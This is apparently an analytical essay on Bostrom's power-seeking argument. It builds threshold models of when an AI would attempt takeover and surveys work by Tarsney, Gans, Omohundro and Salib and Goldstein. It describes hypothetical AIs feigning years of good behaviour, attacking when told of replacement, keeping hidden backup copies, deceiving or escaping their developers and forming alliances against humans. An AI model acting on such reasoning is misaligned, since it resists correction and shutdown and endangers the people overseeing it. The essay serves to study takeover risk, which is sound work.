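An agent that sees no rivals may still suspect that it is in another superintelligence's simulation. Bostrom raises this case in footnote 20, but says only that the agent's instrumental reasons would then depend on which kinds of simulation it thinks it is most likely to be in.

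Bostrom had good reason to stop there, because the possibility of a simulation makes acquisition harder to predict without making restraint the obvious alternative. If the pi agent suspects that someone is testing new AIs and deleting the ones that seize power, it has a reason to behave well, at least until it is confident that the test is over. If it thinks the simulation will end next week whatever it does, it should grab every computer it can today. If the simulator will stop the program once it takes too much computing power, acquiring more computers might end the agent, since its simulated computers have to run on real ones.

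### What the essay on the cosmic host adds

Twelve years later, Bostrom returned to unseen superintelligences at much greater length in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft essay in bullet points. The "cosmic host" is his term for whatever entity or set of entities has preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale, such as very advanced civilizations, simulators or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because any of several possibilities would be enough for one. For instance, we may be living in a simulation, or the universe may be so large that it contains many advanced civilizations.

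Most of these beings could never reach us, but Bostrom suggests that they might influence places they don't control by predicting what agents there will do. Suppose a civilization too far away to ever reach Earth can predict how the pi agent would behave, and is willing to calculate digits of pi in its own galaxy if the agent would respect its wishes. If the pi agent values digits wherever they exist and realizes that such an arrangement is possible, it has a reason to cooperate.

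Bostrom concludes that there may be norms at the cosmic scale and that a superintelligence would have both moral and prudential reasons to respect them. He expects superintelligences to comply insofar as the reasons are prudential. These prudential reasons are also convergent instrumental reasons, since they would apply to agents with many different final goals, but they favour cooperation and modesty over taking as much as possible. Bostrom doesn't make this comparison, and the essay doesn't cite the 2012 paper.

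Bostrom develops the qualification about unseen rivals, but he doesn't estimate how strong the reason for restraint would be compared with the value of a galaxy's worth of computers. That reason would probably affect some agents more than others. He observes that people would much rather be certain of using one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of using a hundred. The pi agent, if it values every digit equally, would be indifferent between the two and would take the gamble if the prize were 101 galaxies. A small chance of angering an unseen superior might therefore restrain an agent with human-like values but not the pi agent.

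We also don't know what the norms would require. Bostrom allows that the host might consist mostly of AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended goals. If such failures generally produced the same goal, he writes, the host might prefer that our own attempt fail too. An AI that deferred to that host would be no safer for us.

The host probably wouldn't make the no-rivals premise false either. A simulator could intervene in our world but might have reasons not to, and a civilization beyond our reach couldn't defend the Earth. The 2005 note explicitly allows several singletons to exist in one universe if they are too far apart to affect each other.

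### Tarsney on when agents prefer power

The exceptions leave open the more general question of how far anyone can predict an agent's pursuit of power without knowing its goals or situation. Tarsney uses decision trees and random goals, which allow a more exact answer. In his terms, a lottery is the set of probabilities that a strategy gives to the possible outcomes, and an agent's power depends on the range of lotteries still available to it.

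Tarsney assumes very little about how the agent's random utility function is chosen. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function, that every pattern of utilities is possible, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

Three outcomes, A, B and C, are enough to show how power relates to choice. In each row of the table, the agent chooses between two branches.

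| First branch | Second branch | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally likely | The same lottery, or A for certain | More likely to take the second |
| A, B and C equally likely | Raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/4 | Almost certain to take the second |
| 1/2 A, 1/3 B, 1/6 C | Either 1/3 A, 1/2 B, 1/6 C or 1/6 A, 2/3 B, 1/6 C | Equally likely to take either |
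| Rule out any one outcome, leaving the others at 1/2 | Raise any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 | Depends on what kinds of goals are common |

In the row where the second branch adds A for certain, the agent gains an option and loses nothing. Suppose half of all random agents prefer A to the even lottery. They take the second branch, and the rest have no preference between the branches and choose at random, so three quarters take it overall. In the next row, the second branch lets the agent make whichever outcome it likes best more likely. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes therefore takes that branch, and would even accept some small risk to get there.

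Tarsney uses these two kinds of comparison to support some of Bostrom's subgoals. Survival adds options, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery it would have got by being destroyed. Free information also adds options, because the agent can always ignore it. He is more cautious about resources, because the claim that they help with every possible end requires a good deal of idealization.

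The results are weaker when a choice involves giving something up, as real choices usually do. Tarsney's own example has branches with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the labels A and B are swapped, the second branch contains the first branch's lottery plus another, so in one natural sense it gives more power. But an agent takes the first branch if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B, so the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have chosen the second branch anyway. Tarsney can restore a preference for power by requiring the relabelled copy to lie wholly inside the larger range, away from its edges. A random agent is then more likely to choose the larger range, but not certain to.

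The last row is a three-outcome version of the earlier ten-outcome choice, and his proof that no complete ranking will work depends on it. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose the agent is easy to please: it gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other two a utility of 1. By ruling out the bad outcome, it gets an expected utility of 1. By raising a good one, it gets only 4/5, so it takes the first branch.
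2. Suppose it is hard to please: it gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two a utility of 0. Ruling out a bad outcome gives it 1/2, and raising the good one gives it 3/5, so it takes the second branch.
3. Tarsney's assumptions allow random goals that are nearly always of the first kind, and equally allow random goals that are nearly always of the second kind.
4. A complete ranking has to put one branch above the other or call them equal. Whichever it does, there is a permitted way of choosing random goals on which its prediction fails.

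Tarsney considers one plausible score for power, which is the highest probability an agent can give to each possible event, averaged over all events. With three outcomes there are eight events, counting the event that none of the outcomes occurs and the event that one of them does. The score is 0.69 for the first branch and 0.65 for the second. But if most agents are hard to please, most will take the second branch despite its lower score.

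An agent with absolute power avoids this difficulty because it can choose any possible lottery, so no other position would give it an option it lacks. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, unless they can already expect something very good without it or would have to give up too much to get it.

He doesn't claim that real AIs will have a good chance of taking control. In his model, other agents appear only as fixed probabilities in the tree, so they don't watch the agent and change their plans. The user of the model has to supply the agent's probability of success. So evidence about rivals bears on both whether the pi agent would try to take control and whether it would succeed.

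### How long AI developers stay ahead

Current AI systems are not superintelligent, but their record shows how long one model has been able to lead the others so far. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the index for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. Those 17 led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

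These are the leads of individual models, and a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for over six months. Both that figure and the seven weeks are relevant to whether one developer could leave the others behind.

On the other hand, Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant. It says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only significant changes. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had a score of 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, each with a margin of uncertainty several points wide, so it would be more accurate to call that a tie than a lead.

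The most capable model's potential rivals also include systems that no company controls. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

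More recent figures show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October 2026, reports that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. These results suggest that four months is too short an estimate for some skills, including cyber skills, which would be especially useful for a takeover. They don't show that the overall gap has grown since May, because the tests measure narrower skills than the general index.

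The competition at the top was still close in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, from Artificial Analysis. Google still led a different ranking, in which people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which and vote for the one they prefer. The Chinese technology news site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the scores for the week to 22 November as 1527 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 1511 for Meta's best model and 1506 for Anthropic's. On the usual formula for such scores, Gemini 4 Carbon would win about 53 per cent of votes against Anthropic's best model and about 56 per cent against the best Chinese one.

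Votes measure which answers people like, and benchmarks measure performance on set tasks. Neither measures the ability to resist or defeat another agent, and a small difference in score could hide a large difference in some dangerous skill. The rankings can also miss models that are not publicly available. In Epoch's index, a model's lead begins on its release date, although its developer may already have been using it for some time, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers its most capable security model only to approved customers.

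A more basic problem with treating competing models as rivals in Bostrom's sense is that they don't monitor each other, as Gemini doesn't monitor Claude. If one company's AI tried to seize power, another company's AI would be an obstacle only if somebody noticed the attempt and used the second AI to counter it, or if the second AI had its own reasons to intervene. The rankings show that several developers have systems of similar ability, but not that these systems would be in the right place, with the right access, in time to intervene.

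Even so, the evidence counts against a forecast that treats the absence of rivals as normal. No developer has held much of a lead for long since early 2024, and the rankings don't include governments, which have armies and control over the electricity supply.

### Whether a short lead could become a large one

Seven weeks might be enough if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly. Suppose two developers are on the same path, one of them a fixed time behind the other, and the amount of research their systems can do doubles at regular intervals. At any moment, the leader can do more research than its rival by a factor of

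> 2^(lag / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a lag of 7 weeks | Leader's advantage with a lag of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Four months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| One month | 3 times | 16 times |
| One week | 128 times | About 130,000 times |

If ability doubles every week, a lead that hardly matters at the slower rates becomes enormous, even though the rival is no further behind in time. This is a good reason not to read too much into the short leads of the past few years. They all come from a period when people still did much of the work of improving AI, and they can't rule out a sudden change.

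But the rival still reaches every stage seven weeks after the leader. If the leader finishes a decisive weapon, it has seven weeks to build enough of them, use them and stop its rival from finishing the same weapon. A 128-fold advantage in research would help a great deal with plans and software. It would help much less if the leader had to wait for factories, and everyone else could respond in the meantime with the technology they already had. The rival might also catch up faster by copying or stealing the leader's work.

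The calculation also assumes that ability keeps doubling at the same pace. If improvements become harder to find, the leader slows down first and its rival closes the gap. If each improvement makes the next one easier, the gap widens faster than in the table. Bostrom doesn't discuss either possibility in the 2012 paper, and he didn't argue for a decisive lead until his 2014 book.

Even a large lead over other companies' models would at first belong to the pi agent's developer. The developer can run the same system, inspect it and turn it off, which makes the developer the agent's closest potential opponent. To make the lead its own, the agent has to escape from the company, deceive it or gain control of it, and being better than other companies' models doesn't imply that it can do any of these.

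### Whether several AIs could act together

AIs of equal power need not oppose one another. Suppose that humans hold 40 per cent of the world's power to fight, and three AIs hold 20 per cent each. Any one AI would lose against everybody else, but the three together have 60 per cent and could win. The no-rivals premise would then be true of the alliance, though not of any single AI. The pi agent would have to share the world afterwards, but a third of the world's resources would still produce far more digits than a few rented machines.

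Agents with different goals might struggle to maintain such an alliance, because each would gain by cheating the others. They could address this through the changes of goal that Bostrom describes, if each made keeping its promises a final goal and let the others verify the change. Humans can't let others inspect their minds in this way, so AIs might be able to make firmer agreements with one another than with us.

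AIs with the same goal wouldn't need much of an agreement. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it may be better to tell software agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. A thousand copies of the pi agent would then be more like one agent than a thousand rivals, as long as each wants more digits to be calculated and doesn't care who calculates them. If each copy wants to calculate the digits itself, they have a conflict. In a 2024 essay, Bostrom makes a similar point about systems that all have the preference "I want high reward", since satisfying one may do nothing for the others. He also allows there that, for all anyone knows, AIs with unintended goals may mostly turn out to have the same goal, which would make it easier for them to combine.

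An alliance also has more ways to fail than a single agent. In the example, humans need to win over only one of the three AIs to have a majority of 60 to 40. Each AI therefore has to consider that another might report the plan in return for a safe supply of computers. Bostrom doesn't say how agents would verify each other's goals, and an agent that can rewrite its own goals might fake the evidence or change its goals back later. The AIs would have most reason to worry about the period after a victory, when any two of them could turn on the third and no humans would be left for it to side with.

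## Calculating when an agent that faces opposition would try to take control

The pi agent could join an alliance of AIs, attack alone or keep working for its owners. It would choose whichever option it expects to produce the most digits. The conflict premise is true of the agent if it expects more digits from taking what others hold than from dealing with them, which depends on both its chance of winning and how much it would gain by winning.

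### A rule for a single attempt

In the sentence about the sinister turn, Bostrom's agent compares the digits it expects "if it destroys the human species" with the digits it expects if it goes on cooperating. Read literally, this compares cooperating with successfully destroying humanity. But an agent that faces opposition can only choose to try, and it may fail.

Let S be the value of success to the agent, F the value of failure and C the value of cooperation. If p is the chance of success as the agent sees it, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. The agent prefers the attempt when

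> pS + (1 − p)F > C

As long as success is better than failure, this is the same as

> p > (C − F) / (S − F)

The right-hand side is the agent's threshold. If S is 1 and F is 0, the threshold equals C. An agent that gets 1 per cent as much from cooperation as from control will attack if its chance of success is above 1 per cent, while one that gets 95 per cent as much needs a chance above 95 per cent. Two copies of the same machine, with the same goal and weapons, could therefore behave quite differently if people offered them different terms.

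Nobody can stop a singleton, so p is 1, the term for failure disappears, and the agent only has to check whether S is greater than C. It doesn't need to know how opponents would respond or what they would do to it if it lost. Bostrom's sentence, read literally, is correct for a singleton, but for an agent with a 60 per cent chance of success, the answer depends on all three values.

### How much a larger share is worth

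The rule assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro supports this assumption with the expected utility theorem, which he traces to John von Neumann. Roughly, an agent whose choices under uncertainty are consistent behaves as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the action with the highest average. The threshold depends heavily on how quickly these numbers rise as the agent gets more resources, which the theorem does not determine.

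Suppose that failure would leave the agent with 1 unit of resources, cooperation would give it 10^24 units and success 10^48. These figures are only illustrations. If the agent values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, its threshold is

> (10^24 − 1) / (10^48 − 1), or about 10^-24

If the agent values the logarithm of the number of units it gets, each tenfold increase is worth the same to it. Failure, cooperation and success are then worth 0, 24 and 48, so the threshold is 24/48, or 50 per cent. The next table keeps failure at 1 unit and success at 10^48, and varies what the agent gets by cooperating.

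| Resources under cooperation | Threshold if the agent values resources linearly | Threshold if it values their logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^-36 | 25% |
| 10^24 | 10^-24 | 50% |
| 10^36 | 10^-12 | 75% |
| 10^47, a tenth of the total | 10% | 98% |
| Half of the total | 50% | 99.4% |

The pi agent is close to the linear case if it values every digit equally and gets digits in proportion to its computers. Even if it already had a trillion trillion units, it would try to take control with a very small chance of success, because control would give it a trillion trillion times as much. It would almost certainly lose, so for this agent the conflict premise could be true and the forecast of control false, though people could still die in the attempt.

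The logarithmic agent is far more cautious, and its decision depends heavily on what it would have left if it failed. If failure would leave it with nothing, it would try only if success were certain, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The agent that wants 32 paperclips also has little reason to try, because cooperation can already give it nearly everything it wants. Tarsney's emphasis on agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power fits the logarithmic agent well, but a linear agent may try even when its chance is poor.

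### Why a willing agent might wait

So far the agent has had to choose between attacking now and never attacking. Usually it could also cooperate today and attack later, and C should include the value of that option.

The linear pi agent values ordinary cooperation at almost nothing compared with control. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of winning control today. It expects that chance to be 60 per cent in five years, when it has more machines and better plans, and it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its owners will still be running it then with its goals unchanged. Waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent chance of control, so it waits, even though its chance today is far above 10^-24.

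Its owners would see five years of good behaviour and might conclude that the agent was content with its share. Suppose they then announced that they would replace it next month, and it saw only a 5 per cent chance of getting through the replacement intact. Waiting would now give it a 3 per cent chance of control, so it would do better to attack at once, with a 10 per cent chance. So a low threshold doesn't imply an early attack, and a plan to replace an agent can make it attack sooner.

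### When a lower chance also weakens the motive

According to an AI-generated abstract of his manuscript, Shulman thought a lower chance of winning also weakens an AI's motive to fight. Bostrom cites the manuscript only in a footnote, next to his remark about agents that change their goals to enforce deals, and doesn't use it to work out when an agent would attack.

If a large group of AIs has thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and each AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning, then 80 per cent of the group will try and 64 per cent of the group will succeed. If better defences cut the chance of winning to 20 per cent, only 20 per cent will try and only 4 per cent will succeed. Cutting the chance of winning to a quarter therefore cuts the number of takeovers to a sixteenth, because fewer AIs try and a smaller share of those that try succeed.

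The second effect nearly vanishes for linear agents like the pi agent. With a threshold of 10^-24, they all attack whether their chance of winning is 80 per cent or 20 per cent, unless they prefer to wait. Better defences reduce that chance but don't deter them. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger for agents that are fairly easy to satisfy.

The abstract also mentions two ways to reduce the danger if nobody can build reliably safe AI. One is to build systems whose demands for resources people could easily satisfy. If an agent has no use for anything beyond 10^24 units, success is worth no more to it than cooperation, so it gains nothing by attacking. The other is for people to commit credibly to narrowing the gap between what the agent gets from cooperation and what it would get from a successful attack. This can work on a linear agent too, but people would have to promise it about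 1 per cent of everything to raise its threshold to 1 per cent, and half of everything to raise it to 50 per cent.

### A model in which nobody resists

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a mathematical model of a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region and allocates its resources among the regions. Some actions need resources and some produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows a plan that leads to the highest total.

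They call a plan in one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and yields more, as solar panels eventually do. They call an agent indifferent to a region if it gives the same score to every possible state of the region. Their three theorems concern what such an agent does in that region.

1. If a cheap lunch in the region is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan includes taking resources from the region.
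2. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan includes taking some.
3. This remains true even if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

They illustrate the results with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants bits set to 1. It can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or use a unit of that energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Suppose humans live in a region of four bits, all set to 1, and the agent's own region has four 0s. Using only its own region, the agent could burn two bits and flip the other two. If it burns the four human bits instead, it can flip all four of its own.

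Suppose the agent does care about the human region, but values a 1 there only a third as much as a 1 at home. If it leaves the humans alone, it scores 4 for their bits and 6 for two of its own, for a total of 10. If it burns all the human bits, it scores 12, so its moderate concern for the place where people live doesn't protect them.

The model builds in the capability and no-rivals premises. The agent chooses only among feasible plans and knows how each will turn out, so it never has to consider the chance of failure. The humans are part of a region that responds in a fixed way to the agent's actions. Someone could add resistance by making the human region harder to strip of resources, but would have to decide how much harder. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model covers other agents only if the agent can already predict the outcome of its actions, and they suggest extending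 it to competition between agents of similar power. They also accept that trade could be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from humans, provided the machine isn't much more powerful than all of humanity together.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could harvest the asteroid belt and strip the Earth as well. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules in plants and other living matter. By these figures, the living matter holds about as much energy as the land receives in ten days, so the agent would mainly want the land.

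Their reply works if taking the Earth is safe, but if it's risky, Tipler's point has some force, because abundance raises C. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose people let the pi agent have all the rest, and a failed attack on the Earth would lose it everything. Even if it valued resources linearly, it would then attack only when its chance of failing was below about one in two billion. But an agent that held the rest of the solar system might well have a chance of failing that low. Earlier, when people could still defeat it, it would have only their promise to let it expand.

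### A model in which power has to be acquired

In the model economists call the jungle, there are no property rights, and stronger people can take whatever weaker people have. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, adds a paperclip-making AI to this model. If the AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, it takes everything. Gans omits the proof, which is trivial because he assumes that the AI is stronger.

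He then drops that assumption and gives the AI a strength of zero. It has to spend resources to become stronger, and at each level of strength it can take what all weaker people hold. If f(s) is what a person of strength s holds and c(y) is what the AI has to spend to reach strength y, then it chooses y to maximize

> (the total of f(s) for everyone with strength below y) − c(y)

Suppose human strength is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone holds an equal share of a total wealth of 1. An AI of strength y can then take the wealth of everyone weaker than it, which adds up to y. If it must spend y² to reach that strength, its net gain is y − y², which is greatest when y is one half. It robs the weaker half of humanity and stops, because becoming stronger would use up more wealth than it would bring in. If it must spend only a quarter of y², its net gain keeps rising until y = 1, so it takes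 everything.

Gans treats capability as something the AI must use resources to acquire, which makes unlimited acquisition only one possible result. He also points out that the AI begins with nothing, so to get started it must be able to take resources from the weakest person without using any, perhaps by persuasion or by offering services in return.

But the model still partly assumes that the AI has no rivals, because people in the jungle can't form coalitions. An AI slightly stronger than the strongest individual can therefore rob everyone, one at a time. In a world with police forces and armies, it would have to be stronger than all of them together. The jungle also has no failed attacks, because the stronger side always wins, and using force consumes nothing beyond what the AI spent to become strong.

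Gans's main result, by contrast, is that a paperclip AI would restrain itself, given two assumptions. The AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specializes in power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem that humans have with AI. If it switches on a stronger, power-seeking AI, that AI will take its resources and make no paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the power-seeking AI switched off. It could still use AIs that specialize in research, and it would get its resources by trade.

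This argument applies the usual worry about losing control of an AI to the AI itself, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give its offspring the goal of handing over resources, and replies that the offspring would never be completely certain that it was no longer needed, so it would keep accumulating power. His result no longer holds if an AI can instead improve itself and keep its original goals, and he says his paper can't settle whether it could. Bostrom's software agents can copy themselves, and a copy that also wants more digits calculated would not have the conflict of interest that the proof depends on.

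The proof also assumes that betrayal is certain. If it isn't, the threshold rule can favour switching on a power-seeking offspring. Suppose the pi agent can get 10^24 units of resources by trade, and sees a one in a million chance that the offspring would stay loyal and win it 10^48. If it values resources linearly, it switches the offspring on. An agent that values their logarithm would refuse unless the chance was above 50 per cent. The self-restraint Gans describes is therefore more believable in a cautious agent than in the pi agent. A power-seeking offspring that had betrayed its maker would also be no safer for humans.

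### Whether weaker agents can make conflict wasteful

Gans's weak agents have no defence against a stronger one, but Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, suggests that such agents might have one. He imagines agents that can redesign their own physical structure. In a conflict, each would make itself so complicated that its competitors had to waste resources on observing, modelling and competing with it. He calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction". Because it would use up resources on all sides, everyone would have a reason to prefer peace.

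Weaker agents might survive because it can be much easier to set a problem than to solve it. Omohundro assumes that P is not equal to NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Roughly, it means that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but can't always find quickly. Encryption illustrates the possible imbalance. Anyone can choose a random 128-bit key in an instant, but a machine that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need about eleven million years to try them all.

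The weaker agent lowers S in the rule, because the winner gains less from a victory that uses up so much. Omohundro claims only that "some range" of weaker agents could coexist with stronger ones, without saying how wide it is. Even if the conjecture is true, a particular puzzle may not be hard, because the conjecture concerns the hardest cases. A more serious problem is that a puzzle protects information better than it protects matter. If the pi agent wants the metal in a safe, it can melt the safe without finding the combination. People also can't redesign their bodies as Omohundro's agents can, so they would have to rely on machines to do it for them.

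### When each side expects the other to attack

The threshold rule treats people's behaviour as fixed, but people also weigh their options. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein model both sides' choices together. They argue that under today's law humans and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Each would therefore try to destroy or permanently disempower the other.

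*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a less gloomy result, using a game in which people either trust an AGI (artificial general intelligence) or strike first, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI gets more from cooperating with people who trust it than from fighting them, peace can be stable. War can also be stable, because each side will attack if it expects the other to.

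The threshold rule helps explain why the two models differ. Here are some illustrative payoffs for an AI that gets 0.6 from peace and has a 40 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first.

| AI's choice | Humans hold back | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.6 | 0 |
| Attack | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This AI's chance of winning with a first strike is 40 per cent, below its threshold of 60 per cent, so it prefers peace if people hold back. If it thinks they will attack with probability q, holding back is worth 0.6 × (1 − q) and attacking is worth 0.4 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q. The two are equal when q is one half. If q is higher, the AI attacks, even though it would have preferred peace. If its chance of winning with a first strike rises to 80 per cent, above the threshold, the 0.4 in the table becomes 0.8. The AI then does better by attacking whatever people do, so its side of the game has become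 a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by giving AIs some of the rights that companies have, namely to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. People and AIs could then make many small exchanges that benefit both. Small exchanges require little trust, because neither side loses much if the other cheats, and each can stop dealing with a cheat. A general promise by people not to attack an AI would be much harder to believe, because the AI might be unable to respond once they had broken it.

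Such rights raise C for an agent that has a use for what it can earn, but only to the extent that they are enforced. A court can order a company to pay because the state is stronger than the company. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that people will no longer be able to enforce an equilibrium once AGI surpasses human abilities. It also describes a game in which both sides gain more from cooperation than either could from dominance. Enforcement would matter less in that game, but it isn't clear that the pi agent is playing it, because living alongside humans would have to get the agent more digits than using all their resources itself.

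*Against Coercion* (2026) considers why a superintelligence would stay loyal after people had given it legal personhood and ownership of its computers and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). One of its answers is that AIs would want the legal system to protect them from each other. That is a good reason if there are several AIs of similar strength, each of which would suffer if the rules collapsed. A singleton doesn't need this protection, so the answer works only if the no-rivals premise is false.

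Few people have worked on these questions with formal models. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that builds on Salib and Goldstein's article, finds almost no other game-theoretic analysis of humans facing an AGI. The models also rely on payoffs that the modelers chose. They can show which features of a situation would lead to war, but nobody has measured those features for a superintelligence.

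### Mistakes in applying the rule

An agent whose owners can delete it has something to lose by attempting a takeover. People who reason informally about takeover often overlook this and say that an agent might as well try, because even a small chance of controlling the world is worth having. They would be right if F were equal to C, since the threshold would then be zero. With S at 1 and C at 0.3, the agent needs a 30 per cent chance of success if failure leaves it with nothing, but only about 7 per cent if hidden copies would preserve a value of 0.25 after a defeat. A backup may therefore look purely defensive and still make an agent much more willing to attack.

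Another mistake is to ignore trade. Suppose someone sets C at 0.05, the value of what the agent owns now, and S at 1. The threshold would be 5 per cent. But if the agent could raise its share to 0.3 by selling its work, C should be 0.3. S is also too high if a war would destroy some of what the agent was fighting for and kill people whose production it could have used. If those losses came to 0.3, S would be 0.7 and the threshold would be 0.3/0.7, or about 43 per cent.

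The opposite mistake is to assume that cooperation will stay available. An agent may benefit from its present arrangement and still expect it to end. Suppose cooperation would be worth 0.5 if it lasted ten years and nothing if it ended sooner, and that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the owners scrap the agent. The agent has only about a 35 per cent chance of lasting the ten years, so C is about 0.17. With S at 1 and F at 0, the threshold drops from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. People can make the same mistake if they conclude that the agent will keep trading with them because it needs their factories and power stations. Once it can build its own, they have much less to offer, and C falls at the same time as the agent's chance of winning rises.

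## Comparing the repairs made in the 2014 book and later work

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom does not explain how an agent with rivals would come to have none. He tried to do so in *Superintelligence* (2014) by adding two chapters before the old material. Chapter 5 is about how one AI project might get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and chapter 6 is about the abilities that would let the AI itself take control. Chapter 7 shares its title with the paper and restates the orthogonality and convergence theses. In chapter 8, he uses all of this to argue that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later repaired the argument differently, by asking what would happen if many AI systems sought power and none of them won outright.

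### What changed in the paper's wording

Most of the changes to the two theses are small. The paper describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In the book, Bostrom says only that they are orthogonal and moves the axes to the explanation, where each point on the graph is a "logically possible" agent. In the convergence thesis, he changes "many intelligent agents" to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". "Situated" puts more emphasis on an agent's circumstances, but Bostrom doesn't say which circumstances matter, and neither version requires the agent to be a singleton.

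He also added a reason to expect someone to build an agent like the pi agent. He had already said in the paper that simple goals are easier to build into an AI than human values. In chapter 7 of the book, he points out that a programmer who mainly wants an AI to work as soon as possible would therefore tend to choose a simple goal. This supports the forecast, because the orthogonality thesis shows only that such an agent could exist.

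The context of these claims changed much more. In the paper, Bostrom remarks only in passing that superintelligent agents could be extremely powerful, while in the book he argues for this in the two chapters before chapter 7. The sentence about acquiring unlimited resources and eliminating threats, which appears in the paper's Conclusions without the singleton condition, reappears in chapter 8, still without it. By then, however, Bostrom has argued that the first superintelligence could form a singleton. He also moved the footnote about humans as threats and resources into the main text.

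### How a lead could become a decisive one

The argument in Chapter 5 depends on how the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it, compares with the lag between the leading project and the next. With a two-week takeoff and a four-month lag, the leader finishes its takeoff before its rival starts. If the takeoff lasts twenty years, both projects go through it together, and neither necessarily gets far ahead.

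To estimate the lag, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The Soviet Union took about 49 months to match the American atomic bomb. The two countries first launched people into space about a month apart, and the gap for missiles with several independently aimed warheads was about 60 months. The median of the six gaps is 20 months. He concludes that two projects are very unlikely to undergo a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several probably would undergo a slow one together.

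A takeoff of about a year is harder to judge. Bostrom supposes that each project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before the other, it finishes while its rival is still three months short of the crossover. He thinks this would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

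With these numbers, the leader finishes before its rival reaches the crossover only if its lead is longer than three months. Leading models on Epoch AI's index have typically stayed ahead for about seven weeks. With a lead that short, the rival would already be past the crossover when the leader finished, and would finish seven weeks later.

The gap in ability could still be large, because progress might speed up after the crossover. Bostrom represents this with a simple equation:

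> rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, recalcitrance falls as the system improves, and the system's ability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months. In just under 18 months from the crossover, the system becomes a thousand times as capable.

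A rival might follow the same curve seven weeks behind the leader. When the leader is ten times as capable as it was at the crossover, it would be only 1.7 times as capable as its rival. When it is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, it would be about 65 times as capable as its rival. A short lag can therefore become decisive, but only if recalcitrance keeps falling as the illustration assumes. Bostrom says nobody knows the shape of the curve well. He thinks a fast or medium takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he can't exclude a slow one.

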